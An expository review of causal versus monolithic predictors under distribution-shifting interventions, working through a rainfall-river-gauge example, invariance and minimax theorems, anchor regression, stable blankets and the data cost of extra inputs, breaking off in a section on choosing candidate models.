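# Do models that learn causal structure generalise better than monolithic predictors when interventions shift the data?

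## Causal models, monolithic predictors and hard interventions

A predictive model estimates one variable from others, such as the risk of heart failure from blood pressure or the temperature of a place from its altitude. With enough data, it will predict well on cases from the same distribution as its training data. An intervention, such as giving a drug, fixing a price or switching off a gene, changes part of the system from outside. This shifts the distribution, and variables that used to move together may stop doing so. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of storks. The number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe fairly well, but bringing more storks into a country would not raise its birth rate.

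One response is to build models that predict each variable only from its direct causes and ignore other variables that correlate with it. The alternative is a monolithic predictor, which uses all the other variables, whether or not they are causes. The monolithic predictor has more information, but the causal model relies on relationships that should still hold when other parts of the system change. Which one predicts better after an intervention depends on details that require some terms to describe.

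### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ is the set of causal parents of Xᵢ, meaning its direct causes among the other variables. The function fᵢ can have any form, and the noise term Uᵢ covers everything else that affects Xᵢ. The noise terms are independent of one another. If two were dependent, they would share an unmeasured common cause missing from the model. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child and, in the standard case, no loops.

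The sign := marks an assignment, which, unlike an ordinary equation, runs in only one direction. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x that produces a symptom y according to y = βx + u. Algebra lets us rewrite this as x = (y − u)/β, which could be misread as saying that the symptom produces the disease. Pearl also locates the causal assumptions in the arrows missing from the graph, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one of some strength.

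With independent noise, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ)

Each factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of one variable given its causal parents. The same distribution has many other factorisations, for instance one that conditions each variable on all those later in the list, but only the causal factorisation has factors that correspond to the equations.

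### Hard, soft and shift interventions

A hard intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the model, it deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves every other equation as it was. For the joint distribution this means dropping one factor, which gives the truncated factorisation. After do(Xₖ = x),

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = x)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all i except k,

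for every combination of values in which xₖ equals x, and zero for all others. Nothing in the formula depends on the form of the functions or of the noise. Anyone who has the graph and the ordinary, pre-intervention mechanisms can compute what the intervention will do.

A hard intervention can set a variable to a random value instead of a constant. In a drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who gets the drug. Eberhardt and Scheines treat this as the typical hard intervention in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, though they call it "structural" and other authors call it "surgical" or "ideal". Outside a trial, a patient's age may affect both the treatment and the outcome. Assigning the drug by coin flip removes the arrow from age to treatment, so any remaining association between treatment and outcome cannot be due to age.

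A soft intervention changes a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its parents. Eberhardt and Scheines give income as an example. Assigning incomes at random would be very expensive and probably unethical, but an experimenter could give people an extra $10,000 a year. Their income would be higher but would still depend on education and family background, and family background would still confound the relation between income and health.

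The income supplement is also a shift intervention, a soft intervention that adds something to a variable's value. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the example of moving an object within an image. Bühlmann (2020), in *Rejoinder*, prefers to call a shift a perturbation, because it leaves the graph unchanged, whereas a do-intervention has a strong "decoupling" effect. He advises asking which of the two better approximates the application. The difference matters considerably for a predictor, because an effect shifted by a fixed amount still carries information about its cause, though with an offset, while an effect set by hand carries none.

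Some differences between training and test data are not naturally described as interventions. Richens and Everitt give the examples of selection bias and changes in which variables make up the environment.

### What an intervention does to a chain

Rainfall (X₁) affects the level of a river (X₂), which affects the reading on a gauge (X₃), so the causal graph is X₁ → X₂ → X₃. A model has to predict the river level from the other two variables. In ordinary data both help, and the gauge reading probably helps more, even though it is an effect of the level (an anti-causal predictor). A monolithic predictor will rely heavily on the gauge.

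Now somebody sets the gauge by hand. The truncated factorisation of the chain after do(X₃) is P(X₁)P(X₂ | X₁), which has no factor for the gauge. Rain still raises the river as it did before, so a model that uses only rainfall predicts just as well. The monolithic predictor still gives the gauge the weight it learned in training, and will predict a flood on a dry day if the gauge is set high enough. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three-variable case to motivate its simulated comparison of the two kinds of model.

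It would be a mistake to conclude that the monolithic predictor fails after every intervention. By Bayes' rule, the ideal prediction of a variable from all the others depends on only a few mechanisms:

P(Xᵢ | all the others) ∝ P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ) × ∏ P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ), taken over the children Xⱼ of Xᵢ

A hard intervention can therefore make the monolithic prediction wrong only if it acts on the predicted variable or one of its children. Under any other hard intervention, the monolithic prediction stays correct and is at least as good as the prediction from parents alone, because it uses more information. The following cases are for the chain, with unlimited training data that cover the values in question.

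| Intervention | Predicting rainfall (X₁) | Predicting river level (X₂) | Predicting the gauge (X₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X₁) | set from outside | both correct, monolithic more accurate | no difference |
| do(X₂) | causal correct, monolithic misled | set from outside | no difference |
| do(X₃) | both correct, monolithic more accurate | causal correct, monolithic misled | set from outside |

Excluding the variables set by intervention, the causal model does better than the monolithic predictor in two cases, worse in two and equally well in two. One of the cases where it does worse is predicting rainfall after someone has tampered with the gauge. The river level still predicts rainfall well, but rainfall has no parents in this graph, so the causal model can use only how often it rains.

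Both models have trouble predicting a variable that is set from outside, because its old mechanism no longer operates. Its effects may still indicate its value, but only the monolithic predictor uses them. Scherrer and colleagues therefore did not expect causal models to match monolithic predictors on intervened variables or on variables without parents.

Counting cases also ignores the size of the errors. A model that leaves out a useful variable loses a limited amount of accuracy, but one that relies on a misleading variable can have almost unlimited error. This is why the theoretical argument for causal predictors is a worst-case, or minimax, guarantee.

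### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

All of this assumes that setting the gauge does not affect the rain or the river. Schölkopf and colleagues state the general assumption as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. They illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature also differ, but the effect of altitude on temperature should be nearly the same in both. A model trained in Austria to predict temperature from altitude can therefore be used in Switzerland, whereas one trained to predict altitude from temperature depends on Austria's distribution of altitudes.

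From this principle they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Other factorisations lack this property. If the climate in the river example becomes wetter, only the first factor of the causal factorisation P(X₁)P(X₂ | X₁)P(X₃ | X₂) changes. In the reverse factorisation of the same distribution, P(X₃)P(X₂ | X₃)P(X₁ | X₂), all three factors will generally change.

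Both statements are assumptions about the world that are plausible for many physical systems but less safe elsewhere. For example, if a regulator fixes one price and sellers respond by changing how they set the others, an intervention on one mechanism has altered several. Eberhardt and Scheines mention "fat-hand" interventions, which disturb two variables in a correlated way, but exclude them from their theorems. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue more broadly that the framework's tools are powerful only where the world conforms to its assumptions, and that many of the common assumptions are unnecessary or even counterproductive for an agent in the settings where people live and act.

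### Why observation usually leaves several graphs

The causal model in the river example had the right graph, but finding that graph from data is harder. If two variables X and Y are correlated, the data are compatible with X causing Y, Y causing X, or a common cause of both. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) works through this case and stresses that a larger sample does not help, because any joint distribution can be produced by a model of the form Y := f(X, noise) and by another in the opposite direction.

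A third variable adds some evidence, because graphs differ in the conditional independencies they imply. In the chain, rainfall and the gauge reading are independent once the river level is known. The reversed chain X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ and the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ imply the same independence. Only the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ differs, because X₁ and X₃ are independent until X₂ is known. Graphs that imply the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) explains that, without assumptions about the functions or the noise, observational data can identify a graph only up to its class.

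This seriously limits prediction under intervention, because models in the same class fit the observational data equally well but predict different outcomes when a variable is intervened on. A "causal" model that has learned the reversed chain treats the gauge as a cause of the river level, so its predictions under do(X₃) are wrong in the same way as the monolithic predictor's.

Class size depends heavily on the kind of graph. If every loop-free graph is equally likely, the average class has fewer than four members in the small graphs that researchers have counted, and the average stays below a constant however many variables there are. But almost all loop-free graphs are dense. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that in sparse random graphs, where each variable has a roughly constant number of neighbours, the expected size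 grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. They also proved exponential growth for random graphs that allow unmeasured common causes or feedback loops. They expect useful real-world causal structures to be sparse, so the small average probably does not apply in practice.

There are ways out, and each needs something beyond plain observation:

- **Assumptions about the equations.** If Y is a function of X plus independent noise, a model of the same form generally cannot fit the data in the opposite direction. Schölkopf and colleagues note the best-known exception, a linear function with Gaussian noise.
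- **Data from several environments.** *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores a candidate graph by how many of its conditional distributions change between environments. If shifts really are sparse, a graph with its arrows reversed will tend to need more changes than the true one, as the wetter climate did above.
- **Experiments.** For N variables without hidden common causes, Eberhardt and Scheines report that N − 1 experiments always suffice, and in the worst case are necessary, when each sets a single variable. Twenty variables would need up to 19. One experiment is enough if it applies independent soft interventions to many variables at once, because these leave the arrows in place. Both figures suppose that every experiment reveals the true independencies without sampling error.

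### What a comparison can be comparing

Experiments that compare causal models with monolithic ones may vary several things at once, and the literature does not always distinguish between them.

Restricting the inputs is the simplest step. Any graph that hides most variables from a predictor leaves it with less to learn, which may help when data are scarce, whether or not the arrows represent real causes. A model that sees the parents and children of each variable has restricted inputs but is not causal. Choosing causal inputs is a further step, and the argument from the gauge supports only this one. Scherrer and colleagues can separate the effects of the two steps because they give some models the true parents, some the children and some both.

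Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built networks out of several modules and trained them on data that followed several distinct rules. The modules often did not specialise in different rules, and the modular networks beat a single large network by only a small margin. Networks did better when the researchers assigned each module its own rule. This assignment fixed only which module's output counted for which rule; every module still received the whole input, as in the other modular networks.

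The word "monolithic" has the same ambiguity. Mittal and colleagues use it to mean one big network. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly use it for networks with no explicit structure beyond their layers. Scherrer and colleagues build every model from small separate networks, one per variable, and call a model monolithic if each of these networks sees all the other variables. The argument about interventions concerns inputs, so Scherrer and colleagues' sense is the relevant one. In that sense, a monolithic predictor predicts each variable from all the others, whatever its architecture.

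Finally, a causal model may be given its graph or have to learn it. Testing a model with the true graph measures how much causal structure helps someone who already knows it. A practitioner without expert knowledge would use a model that learns the graph, which must use data for the search and may get arrows wrong.

The question "Do causal models generalise better?" is therefore too loose to answer. A usable version specifies a target variable, an intervention and a number of training examples, and compares the models' errors on data from after the intervention. A common error score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when a model gave more probability to the values that occurred. In the earlier chain example, which model predicts better can change with the target and the place of the intervention, even with unlimited data. With limited data, the monolithic predictor must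 also learn which inputs are irrelevant, and a model that learns its graph must search for it. The more precise question is on which variables, after which interventions and with how much data a model restricted to causal parents predicts better, and how much of its advantage would remain if the restriction were not causal.

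## What theory guarantees for predictors that use only causes

The main theoretical result in favour of causal predictors concerns protection against the worst case. Whether this protection is worth the accuracy they give up under ordinary conditions depends on how often interventions happen, how strong they are, and whether anyone has measured all the causes.

### The minimax theorem

The underlying idea is invariance, which means that a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes when the distribution of those causes changes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) traces this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

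Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turned invariance into a result about prediction error. Let Y be the target, X all the inputs, and S a subset of the inputs for which the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in training and test data. Their predictor is the average of Y given the inputs in S:

f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

The theorem is that f_S minimises the worst-case squared error,

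sup E_P[(Y − f(X))²], taken over all distributions P in 𝒫,

among all continuous functions f, including those that use inputs outside S. The class 𝒫 contains every distribution that has the same P(Y | X_S) as the training data, apart from a technical condition on densities.

The proof compares f_S with a rival function f that also uses inputs outside S. For any test distribution Q in the class, we can construct a second distribution P that keeps the joint distribution of Y and X_S from Q but draws the remaining inputs independently of both. P is also in the class, because Y still depends on X_S in the same way. Under P the remaining inputs carry no information about Y, so f cannot have a lower error than f_S. The error of f_S is the same under P as under Q, so the worst error of f over the class is at least as large as that of f_S.

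The theorem holds for any invariant set. The target's causal parents form such a set if the inputs include all of them, no hidden variable affects both them and the target, and the interventions do not change the target's own mechanism. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives the linear version, in which the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error over all interventions on variables other than the target. *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) is related work.

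The proof of this result needs a test distribution in which the other inputs no longer depend on the target. A hard intervention of ordinary size can produce one, although people often summarise the result as protection against arbitrarily strong interventions. Strength does matter for interventions that leave the dependence in place, such as shifts. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to hidden variables and shows the same division. The causal function is optimal if some intervention removes the confounding or if the interventions are unbounded, but it may not be if the interventions are bounded and none removes the confounding.

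They also point out a difficulty that the theorem leaves out because it compares ideal functions rather than learned ones. An intervention may push an input outside the range of the training data, where the data don't determine what the function does. If training never included more than 50 mm of rain, even a causal model's prediction for 200 mm is a guess. Christiansen and colleagues show that this case requires strong assumptions, such as that the function continues in a straight line.

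### The river chain in numbers

Suppose that the equations of the chain from rainfall (X₁) to river level (X₂) to gauge (X₃) are linear:

X₁ := U₁, X₂ := X₁ + U₂, X₃ := X₂ + U₃

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict the river level.

The causal predictor is X₁. Its error is U₂, which has variance 1, so its mean squared error is 1. The monolithic predictor also uses the gauge, and its best rule is (X₁ + X₃)/2. Rainfall and the gauge reading each differ from the river level by an independent error of variance 1. Averaging them halves that variance, so the mean squared error is 0.5.

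When someone sets the gauge to c, the monolithic rule's error becomes X₁/2 + U₂ − c/2, with a mean square of 1.25 + c²/4. The causal predictor's mean squared error stays at 1, so the monolithic rule is worse for every value of c, even c = 0, where the gauge shows its usual average. The extra error at c = 0 comes entirely from the broken link, because the rule still halves the weight on rainfall to use a gauge reading that is no longer informative.

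In a less extreme case, a fault replaces the gauge reading with a random number with the reading's usual variance of 3. Nobody looking at the gauge readings alone would notice. The monolithic predictor's error is then 1.25 + 3/4 = 2.0, twice the causal predictor's.

If this fault affects one test case in twenty, the monolithic predictor's average error is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.575, against 1 for the causal predictor. The monolithic predictor is therefore more accurate on average, even though it is less accurate in the cases where the fault occurs. The two predictors break even when the fault affects one case in three. A larger intervention lowers that threshold. If someone sets the gauge to 10, the monolithic predictor's error in that case is 26.25, and the two break even when this happens in about one case in fifty.

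So the theorem does not imply that causal predictors do better on average, and a benchmark that reports average error over mostly undisturbed data can favour the monolithic predictor without contradicting the theorem. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved an average-case result for one setting, in which the strength of the link from the target to one of its effects varies randomly from task to task. If the strengths average zero, the invariant predictor's average error is no higher than that of a regression on the pooled training data. If they average something else, the same holds once the strengths vary enough. On a data set of pupils' exam results from different schools, their method did about as well as pooling, which they suggest may be because the schools did not differ much.

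### Bounded shifts and anchor regression

Many disturbances are shifts rather than hard interventions. Suppose the gauge drifts and reads s too high, so that X₃ := X₂ + U₃ + s. Its reading still rises and falls with the river, and the monolithic rule's error is 0.5 + s²/4. This is below the causal predictor's error of 1 for any drift smaller than about 1.4.

If the drift is at most S in either direction, the linear rule with the lowest worst-case error uses both inputs, giving the gauge a weight of 1/(2 + S²) and rainfall the rest. Its worst-case error is (1 + S²)/(2 + S²). This is below the causal predictor's error of 1 for every finite S, so the causal predictor is never the best choice by this measure when the bound is known. As S grows, the rule approaches the causal predictor. The last column of the table shows the rule for drifts of up to 2.

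| Test data | X₁ (causal) | (X₁ + X₃)/2 (monolithic) | (5X₁ + X₃)/6 (compromise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| gauge shifted by 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| gauge shifted by 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.17 |
| gauge redrawn at random, variance 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| gauge set to 10 | 1 | 26.25 | 3.81 |

Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds such compromises from data. It requires an anchor, a variable A that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects, such as the year, the region or the experimental batch. The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor explains and the rest, and chooses the coefficients b that minimise

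E[(part not explained by A)²] + γ E[(part explained by A)²]

With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between years or regions. As γ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and moves the inputs in enough different ways.

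Their central theorem is that, for any coefficients b, the penalised training error above equals the worst-case test error over a set of shifts. The set contains shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times as strong as in training. In the river example, if an anchor with variance 1 disturbs only the gauge, γ = 4 gives the compromise rule in the table. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions in which the anchor did not move the training data.

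Their example has a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the target: X := A + H + U_X and Y := X + 2H + U_Y. The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares gives about 1.67 because a high X also indicates a high H. Predicting with the causal coefficient gives an error of 5 however far X shifts. The error of least squares is 3.2 with no shift and passes 5 at a shift of 2. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has an error of 4.0 with no shift and reaches 5 at a shift of about 3.5. For moderate shifts, even someone who knew the true causal effect would therefore predict better with one of the other two methods.

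Choosing γ is difficult in practice. Bühlmann suggests setting it to the expected strength of future disturbances relative to those in the training data, or leaving out each environment in turn and choosing the γ that minimises the worst error on the environments left out. The second option assumes that new environments fall within the range of the old ones, and he concedes that no rule is fully satisfactory yet. Guarantees for bounded shifts were limited to linear models until *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) extended the approach to nonlinear ones.

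A monolithic predictor can come to behave like a causal one without a graph if its training data contain strong enough disturbances of the right variables. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) work through what is in effect the river chain, with a gauge whose drift differs between training environments. If the drift has variance V, ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives the gauge a weight of 1/(2 + V), which is 0.5 with no drift and 0.1 when V = 8. They prove for linear models in general that the weights on directly disturbed effects of the target go to zero as the training interventions get stronger, whereas a disturbed cause can keep its weight. A monolithic predictor is therefore at risk when it is trained on mild disturbances and tested on severe ones.

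### Keeping the effects that nobody disturbs

The causal predictor discards every effect of the target, although interventions may target only some of them. Suppose the river has a second gauge, X₄ := X₂ + U₄, that nobody can tamper with. A predictor that uses rainfall and the second gauge has an error of 0.5 whatever happens to the first gauge. The causal predictor still has an error of 1, so it gains nothing by discarding the second gauge.

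Pfister and colleagues call the right set of inputs the stable blanket. Its construction has two steps:

1. Remove every child of the target on which interventions act directly, along with all descendants of those children. If a website displays the first gauge's reading, the display has to go too, because it passes on the tampered value.
2. From the inputs that remain, take the smallest set that makes all the others irrelevant to the target.

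The stable blanket provably consists of the target's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children. It also provably gives the lowest average error among all input sets whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. With no interventions, it is the Markov blanket, the set of inputs that an ideal monolithic predictor would use, and it shrinks to the causal parents when every variable except the target is intervened on. A monolithic predictor and one that uses only causes are therefore the two ends of a range, and where the best predictor falls depends on which variables are intervened on.

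*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the two groups, while another may not. If the second symptom is unaffected, a model that uses it along with the causes is just as stable as one that uses only the causes, and could well be more accurate. The paper also derives bounds on how many labelled cases from the new population it takes to find out.

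Someone without a causal graph has to search for stable sets of inputs. Pfister and colleagues test which subsets have a constant relation to the target across training environments, then average the predictions from those that are both stable and accurate. This can work only if the training environments include the relevant disturbances. For example, a gauge that nobody tampered with during training will pass every test, even if someone tampers with it later. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that invariance can be tested across training environments but must be assumed for the test data, and they believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type.

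The largest stable set is not always the safest. The proof of the minimax theorem allows every input outside S to become independent noise. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* considers a narrower class of shifts, in which some variables respond to their parents in arbitrary new ways while all other mechanisms stay fixed.

The independent noise that the proof relies on may then be impossible to produce. According to *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021), a smaller stable set can have the lower worst-case error. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the construction to graphs with unmeasured variables and feedback loops, but does not show how to identify the best set from data.

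### Disturbed targets and missing causes

The guarantee for causal parents fails if an intervention acts on the target itself. Suppose a dam upstream releases water and raises the river by t. The causal predictor uses only the rain, so its error rises to 1 + t². The monolithic rule's error is 0.5 + t²/4, which is lower for every t. Predicting from the gauge alone gives an error of 1, which is lower still for large releases. This predictor is invariant under the intervention even though it uses an effect instead of the cause, because the gauge measures the river's level whatever makes the river rise.

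A shift in a hidden common cause can do similar damage. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated such a shift and compared predictions from the true causal effect, least squares and anchor regression at γ = 5. The causal effect gave the worst predictions at every size of shift.

Unmeasured parents are probably the most common problem in practice. If the measured parents are C and the unmeasured ones U, the relation that a model can learn in environment e is

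P_e(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) P_e(U | C) dU

The first factor in the integral is the target's mechanism, which stays fixed. But the second factor can change between environments, so the measured parents may not be an invariant set.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study what to do in this case. In their example, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is unmeasured. Another variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, is neither a cause nor an effect of Y but serves as a proxy for C₁. With unit variances and undisturbed training data, predicting from C₂ alone gives an error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If the mean of C₁ then shifts by δ, the errors become 2 + δ² without X and 1.5 + δ²/4 with it, so the proxy helps even more. If X instead becomes noisier, with extra variance δ², the error without X stays at 2 and the error with X rises to 1.5 + δ²/4, so including the proxy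 makes predictions worse once δ² exceeds 2.

No fixed set of inputs is best for both shifts, but each shift changes the input distribution differently. Extra noise in X raises its variance and weakens its correlation with C₂, while a shift in C₁ moves the mean of X. Zuo and Wang's method uses many training environments to learn a rule that chooses inputs based on summary statistics like these. In a new environment, it computes the statistics from unlabelled data and uses them to decide whether to keep the proxy. The method beat fixed choices of inputs, including causal and invariant ones, in simulations and two applications, although the gains on census income data were small.

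The method needs training environments in which some shifts break the proxy. Some shifts also cannot be distinguished using the inputs alone. For example, adding δ to C₁ has the same effect on the distribution of X and C₂ as adding δ directly to X, but the predictor should keep the proxy in the first case and, if δ is large, drop it in the second.

### Guarantees without a causal graph

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the guarantee remains without any causal assumptions. The analysis requires data with finite variances from two environments, both of which may already be disturbed. The predictor is linear, but the process behind the data need not be.

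Their estimator minimises the average error in the two environments plus γ/2 times a penalty. The penalty measures how far the coefficients are from a solution β of

(G₁ − G₂)β = Z₁ − Z₂

where G is the matrix of average products of the inputs with one another and Z the vector of their average products with the target. At such a solution, small changes to the coefficients affect the error equally in both environments. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals the worst-case error over all distributions whose averages, variances and correlations stay within a bound. The bound widens with γ in the directions in which the two environments differ. As in anchor regression, γ = 0 gives least squares on the pooled data.

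The limit for large γ is causal only under extra conditions. One is that the average product of each input with the causal predictor's error is the same in both environments. In the river chain, this condition holds if the second environment adds random drift to the gauge, and the limit is then the causal rule, X₁. If the second environment instead redraws the gauge independently with variance 3, the condition fails because the gauge no longer carries information about U₂. The equation then gives the rule 2X₁, which has an error of 2 in both environments, twice that of the causal predictor. Equal performance across environments therefore does not show that a model has found the causes.

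In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) drop the directed graph but keep the assumption that interventions are local. They consider a laboratory that has tried some combinations of gene knockouts and wants to predict the effects of the others. Their interventional factor model describes the distribution of the measurements x as a product of factors, each depending on only some of the interventions. The factors need not be mechanisms, and the system may contain feedback loops and hidden variables.

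In their smallest example there are three interventions, each either off (0) or on (1), and two factors:

p(x; σ₁, σ₂, σ₃) ∝ f₁(x; σ₁, σ₂) f₂(x; σ₂, σ₃)

The laboratory has data for six of the eight combinations but has never switched on all three interventions together. Dividing p(x; 1,1,0) by p(x; 0,1,0) cancels the second factor and leaves the effect of switching on the first intervention while the second is on. By assumption this effect does not depend on the third, so

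p(x; 1,1,1) ∝ p(x; 0,1,1) × p(x; 1,1,0) / p(x; 0,1,0)

All three distributions on the right are in the training data. The other missing combination, (1,0,1), follows in the same way. Knowing which interventions interact makes the prediction possible, and no step requires knowing which variable causes which.

This knowledge must come from a source such as the physical layout of the system or a structure-learning method, and it may not be enough. If the laboratory had never switched on the first two interventions together, the data would not determine f₁ for that pair, and the model could not predict the effect of all three together. A causal graph supports a stronger inference than an interventional factor model, which can only recombine the effects of interventions already tried. If every variable is measured, the graph's truncated factorisation predicts the effect of a hard intervention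 from observational data alone.

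## Why structure should save data, and what learning it costs

The guarantees for causal predictors compare ideal functions, but a real model must estimate its weights from a limited sample, and every extra input adds a weight it can get wrong. This is a second reason to expect structured models to do better, and it applies even when nobody intervenes.

### The price of an extra input

For linear regression, the price has an exact formula. Suppose the target is a linear function of d inputs plus noise of variance σ², and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. A least-squares fit to n samples then has an expected squared error of σ² plus an excess of

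σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that the worst-case excess is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for any input distribution, so other distributions can lower it only a little. No other method has a lower worst-case excess over all possible weights than least squares. To beat least squares, a method has to assume something about the weights, such as that most are zero.

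Suppose only one input matters and σ² = 1. The table gives the excess error of a model that uses only this input and of models that also use 8 or 18 irrelevant inputs.

| Inputs used | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 19 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 0.019 |

A monolithic predictor has 9 inputs in a system of 10 variables and 19 in a system of 20. Its disadvantage therefore grows with the number of variables, and grows more than proportionally when data are scarce. With ten times the data, the gap between a predictor with 1 input and one with 19 falls from 0.23 to 0.018.

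This saving comes from having few inputs, whether or not they are causes. Adding 17 unrelated variables to the river chain with Gaussian noise gives a monolithic predictor of the river level 19 inputs. With 30 samples and no intervention, its expected error is 1.45, compared with 1.04 for the causal predictor, which uses only rainfall. Their errors are equal at 38 samples, and with 100 the monolithic predictor's error is 0.62, compared with 1.01 for the causal predictor. But a model that uses only rainfall and the gauge, which is an effect of the river level, has a lower error than either, at 0.54 with only 30 samples.

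Scarce data make the monolithic predictor vulnerable to interventions that would be harmless with more data. With unlimited data, it gives an irrelevant input a weight of zero, so setting that input doesn't affect its predictions. With 100 samples and 19 independent inputs of variance 1, each weight has an expected squared error of 1/80. Setting one irrelevant input to 10 then raises the excess error from 0.24 to 1.48. With 1,000 samples, the same intervention raises it only to 0.12.

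When a causal model outperforms a monolithic predictor after an intervention, the gap may therefore have two causes. One is badly estimated weights, and this part of the gap disappears as the training data grow. The other is the predictor's reliance on a gauge that has been tampered with. This part remains, because more training data only reinforce that reliance.

### Neural networks and the number of dimensions

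A linear model has one weight per input, so the amount of data it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Flexible models can need far more. For example, a grid with ten values per input has 100 points for two inputs and a billion for nine.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, analyse a simplified model of this problem. They treat a neural network as a linear function of its parameters, with random Gaussian features, and assume that a target with m input dimensions has about Ω²ᵐ free parameters, for some constant Ω. The exponential growth is thus an assumption, which they take from earlier work on regression. With one output and more samples than parameters, the expected test error is

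R × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

where p is the number of parameters in the network and R is the part of the target that they cannot represent. This is the least-squares formula again, with R in place of the noise. R depends heavily on m. With the value of Ω that they fitted to their experiments, 1.57, a network with 1,000 effective parameters leaves about 6% of the target's variance unrepresented when there are two input dimensions, and 89% when there are nine.

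Boopathy and colleagues define a modular network as a sum of small networks, each of which receives only b combinations of the inputs. If the target has the same form, b replaces m in the expression for R. They conclude that the number of samples needed no longer depends on m, but this is slightly too strong. The result requires more samples than parameters, and the proof assumes more than m × b parameters, so the number of samples must still grow at least in proportion to m, though this is still an enormous improvement on exponential growth.

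The result is relevant to structured models because the modules restrict the inputs. If each variable has only a few causal parents, those parents can serve as the b combinations, as can any other small set of inputs sufficient for the prediction.

Their first test used targets that were sums of sine waves, each depending on a single weighted combination of the inputs. The number of samples ordinary networks needed grew roughly exponentially as the number of inputs rose from 2 to 9, as the theory predicts. Modular networks with randomly initialised modules did even worse, although their architecture matched the target. Gradient descent did not reliably find the right combinations, much as Mittal and colleagues found that modules often fail to specialise.

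Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training that looks for input combinations that let the modules fit the data with small weights. They reasoned that wrong combinations make fitting harder. Modular networks with this step needed less data than either alternative, and their modules aligned with the true combinations. In the larger tasks, they did nearly as well as networks given the true combinations. They still needed more data as the number of inputs grew, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training.

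In the second test, Compositional CIFAR-10, each input joined several small photographs, and the networks had to classify each one. With six photographs per input, in combinations of classes that never occurred in training, the ordinary network classified 42.6% of the photographs correctly, the plain modular network 45.3% and the one with the extra step 49.9%. All modules shared the same weights, so some of the advantage over the ordinary network may come from learning one classifier instead of six. The benefit of the extra step disappeared when the training images contained heavy noise.

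In these experiments, knowing the right structure saved a lot of data, much more than having an architecture that could express it. None of the experiments involved an intervention on a causal variable, so they support the argument for restricting inputs but do not test the argument for choosing causes.

### Choosing among candidate models with a few new samples

A practitioner may have a list of input sets that could be invariant, plus a few labelled examples from after the shift. Kostin and colleagues analyse how much such a list helps in linear regression. They assume n_P samples, usually many, from a source distribution P and n_Q samples, usually few, from the target distribution Q. For each candidate set, they train one model on the source data using only the inputs in that set.

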